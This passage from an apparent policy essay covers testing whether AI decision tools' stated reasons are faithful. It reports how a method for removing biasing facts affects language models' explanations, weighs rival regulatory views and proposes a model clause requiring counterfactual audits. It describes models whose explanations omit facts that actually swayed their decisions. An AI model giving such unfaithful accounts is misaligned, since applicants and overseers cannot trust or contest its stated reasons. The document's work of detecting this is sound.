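| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| Stereotypes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 10.2% | 13.4% |

The method worked very well on hints, which are easy to remove cleanly. On stereotypes the improvements were smaller, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential facts left out of the explanations fell from 12 to 6. For Qwen3.5-9B, it didn't fall. That model gave different facts as its reasons each time it answered the same question, so the second model removed different things on each run and new hidden influences replaced the old ones.

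The method also does not address explanations that cite facts with no effect. Luo and colleagues combined it with a technique that splits a question into parts and answers each separately. This raised the correlation to 0.89 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Qwen3.5-27B, but lowered it slightly for Gemma compared with removal alone.

This method would be harder to use on a hiring tool than on these short questions, because a three-sentence rationale might cite only ward experience, and removing everything else would delete the nurse's licence and references. The hospital would have to keep the facts that the job requires, or require a much fuller list of reasons from the tool. The method also changes who gets the job, so the hospital would need a new bias audit as well as a new test of the explanations.

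### Rival policies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would regulate these tools without testing explanations. She proposed barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a model simple enough to read directly performs equally well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that was always right would amount to the model itself. She also argues that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consists of well-defined facts.

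This is a strong position for credit, because lenders already have their data in columns and a readable model would make most of the tests described here unnecessary. It is harder to apply to job applications, which are mostly free text. The hospital could have a language model extract the months of ward experience, the licence and the dates, and let a short points system decide. The reasons would then be exact, and a recruiter could check the extracted facts against the application. But this would leave out some useful information, such as what a referee's letter conveys about the nurse. A verification requirement that exempts readable models would encourage deployers to use them, as Rudin recommends, without forcing deployers to give up tools that work better.

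Others would regulate outcomes because they think the public interest lies in who gets jobs, loans and care. A regulator can measure that for any tool without first defining an explanation. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's law as shifting attention from the technology to its results, though the law also requires deployers to describe each adverse decision. Outcome rules protect groups better than explanations do, but they don't give the nurse anything to correct or contest.

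A third group would treat explanations as justifications. A court judges an official's decision by whether the stated reasons support it, and doesn't investigate what the official was thinking. By the same standard, the hospital's letter publicly commits it to a reason, and the nurse can argue that ten months is enough. This view avoids hard questions about what really drives a model, and it lets people dispute the stated reason even when nobody can test the tool.

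A rejection letter that gives short experience as the reason is good advice only if the hospital is bound by that reason. If it is, a nurse who comes back with five years of ward work should get through, but the tool would reject her again. Running the tool on her application with only the experience changed would reveal this broken commitment, so people who take justifications seriously have good reason to support the test.

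Treating explanations only as justifications would also defeat one purpose of US credit notices. Their legislative history, as Shanklin and colleagues recount it, shows that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The notices can have that effect only if a lender can't give an innocent reason in place of the real one.

None of these policies replaces verification for a tool that reads free text and writes the reasons for its own decisions. Readable models are the better choice where they perform as well as such a tool, and outcome audits should continue alongside the tests.

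### A model clause

The clause below puts the main duty on the deployer, which sends the letters and keeps the files. Separate guidance would set out the sample plans, the limit for facts that rarely matter, the exemption for readable models and the arrangements for shared tests.

> A deployer that gives reasons for adverse decisions made with a decision tool must have an independent tester check those reasons before use, every year and after any change to the tool. The tester must resubmit real cases with one fact changed at a time, and must choose some of the facts regardless of the reasons given. The provider must permit the test. For each fact, the results must show with 95 percent confidence that the reasons omit it in under 5 percent of the cases where changing it reversed the output. The deployer must keep exact inputs and version records and publish every result. If the tool fails,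 the deployer must correct affected notices, reconsider affected decisions and withhold the tool's reasons until it passes.
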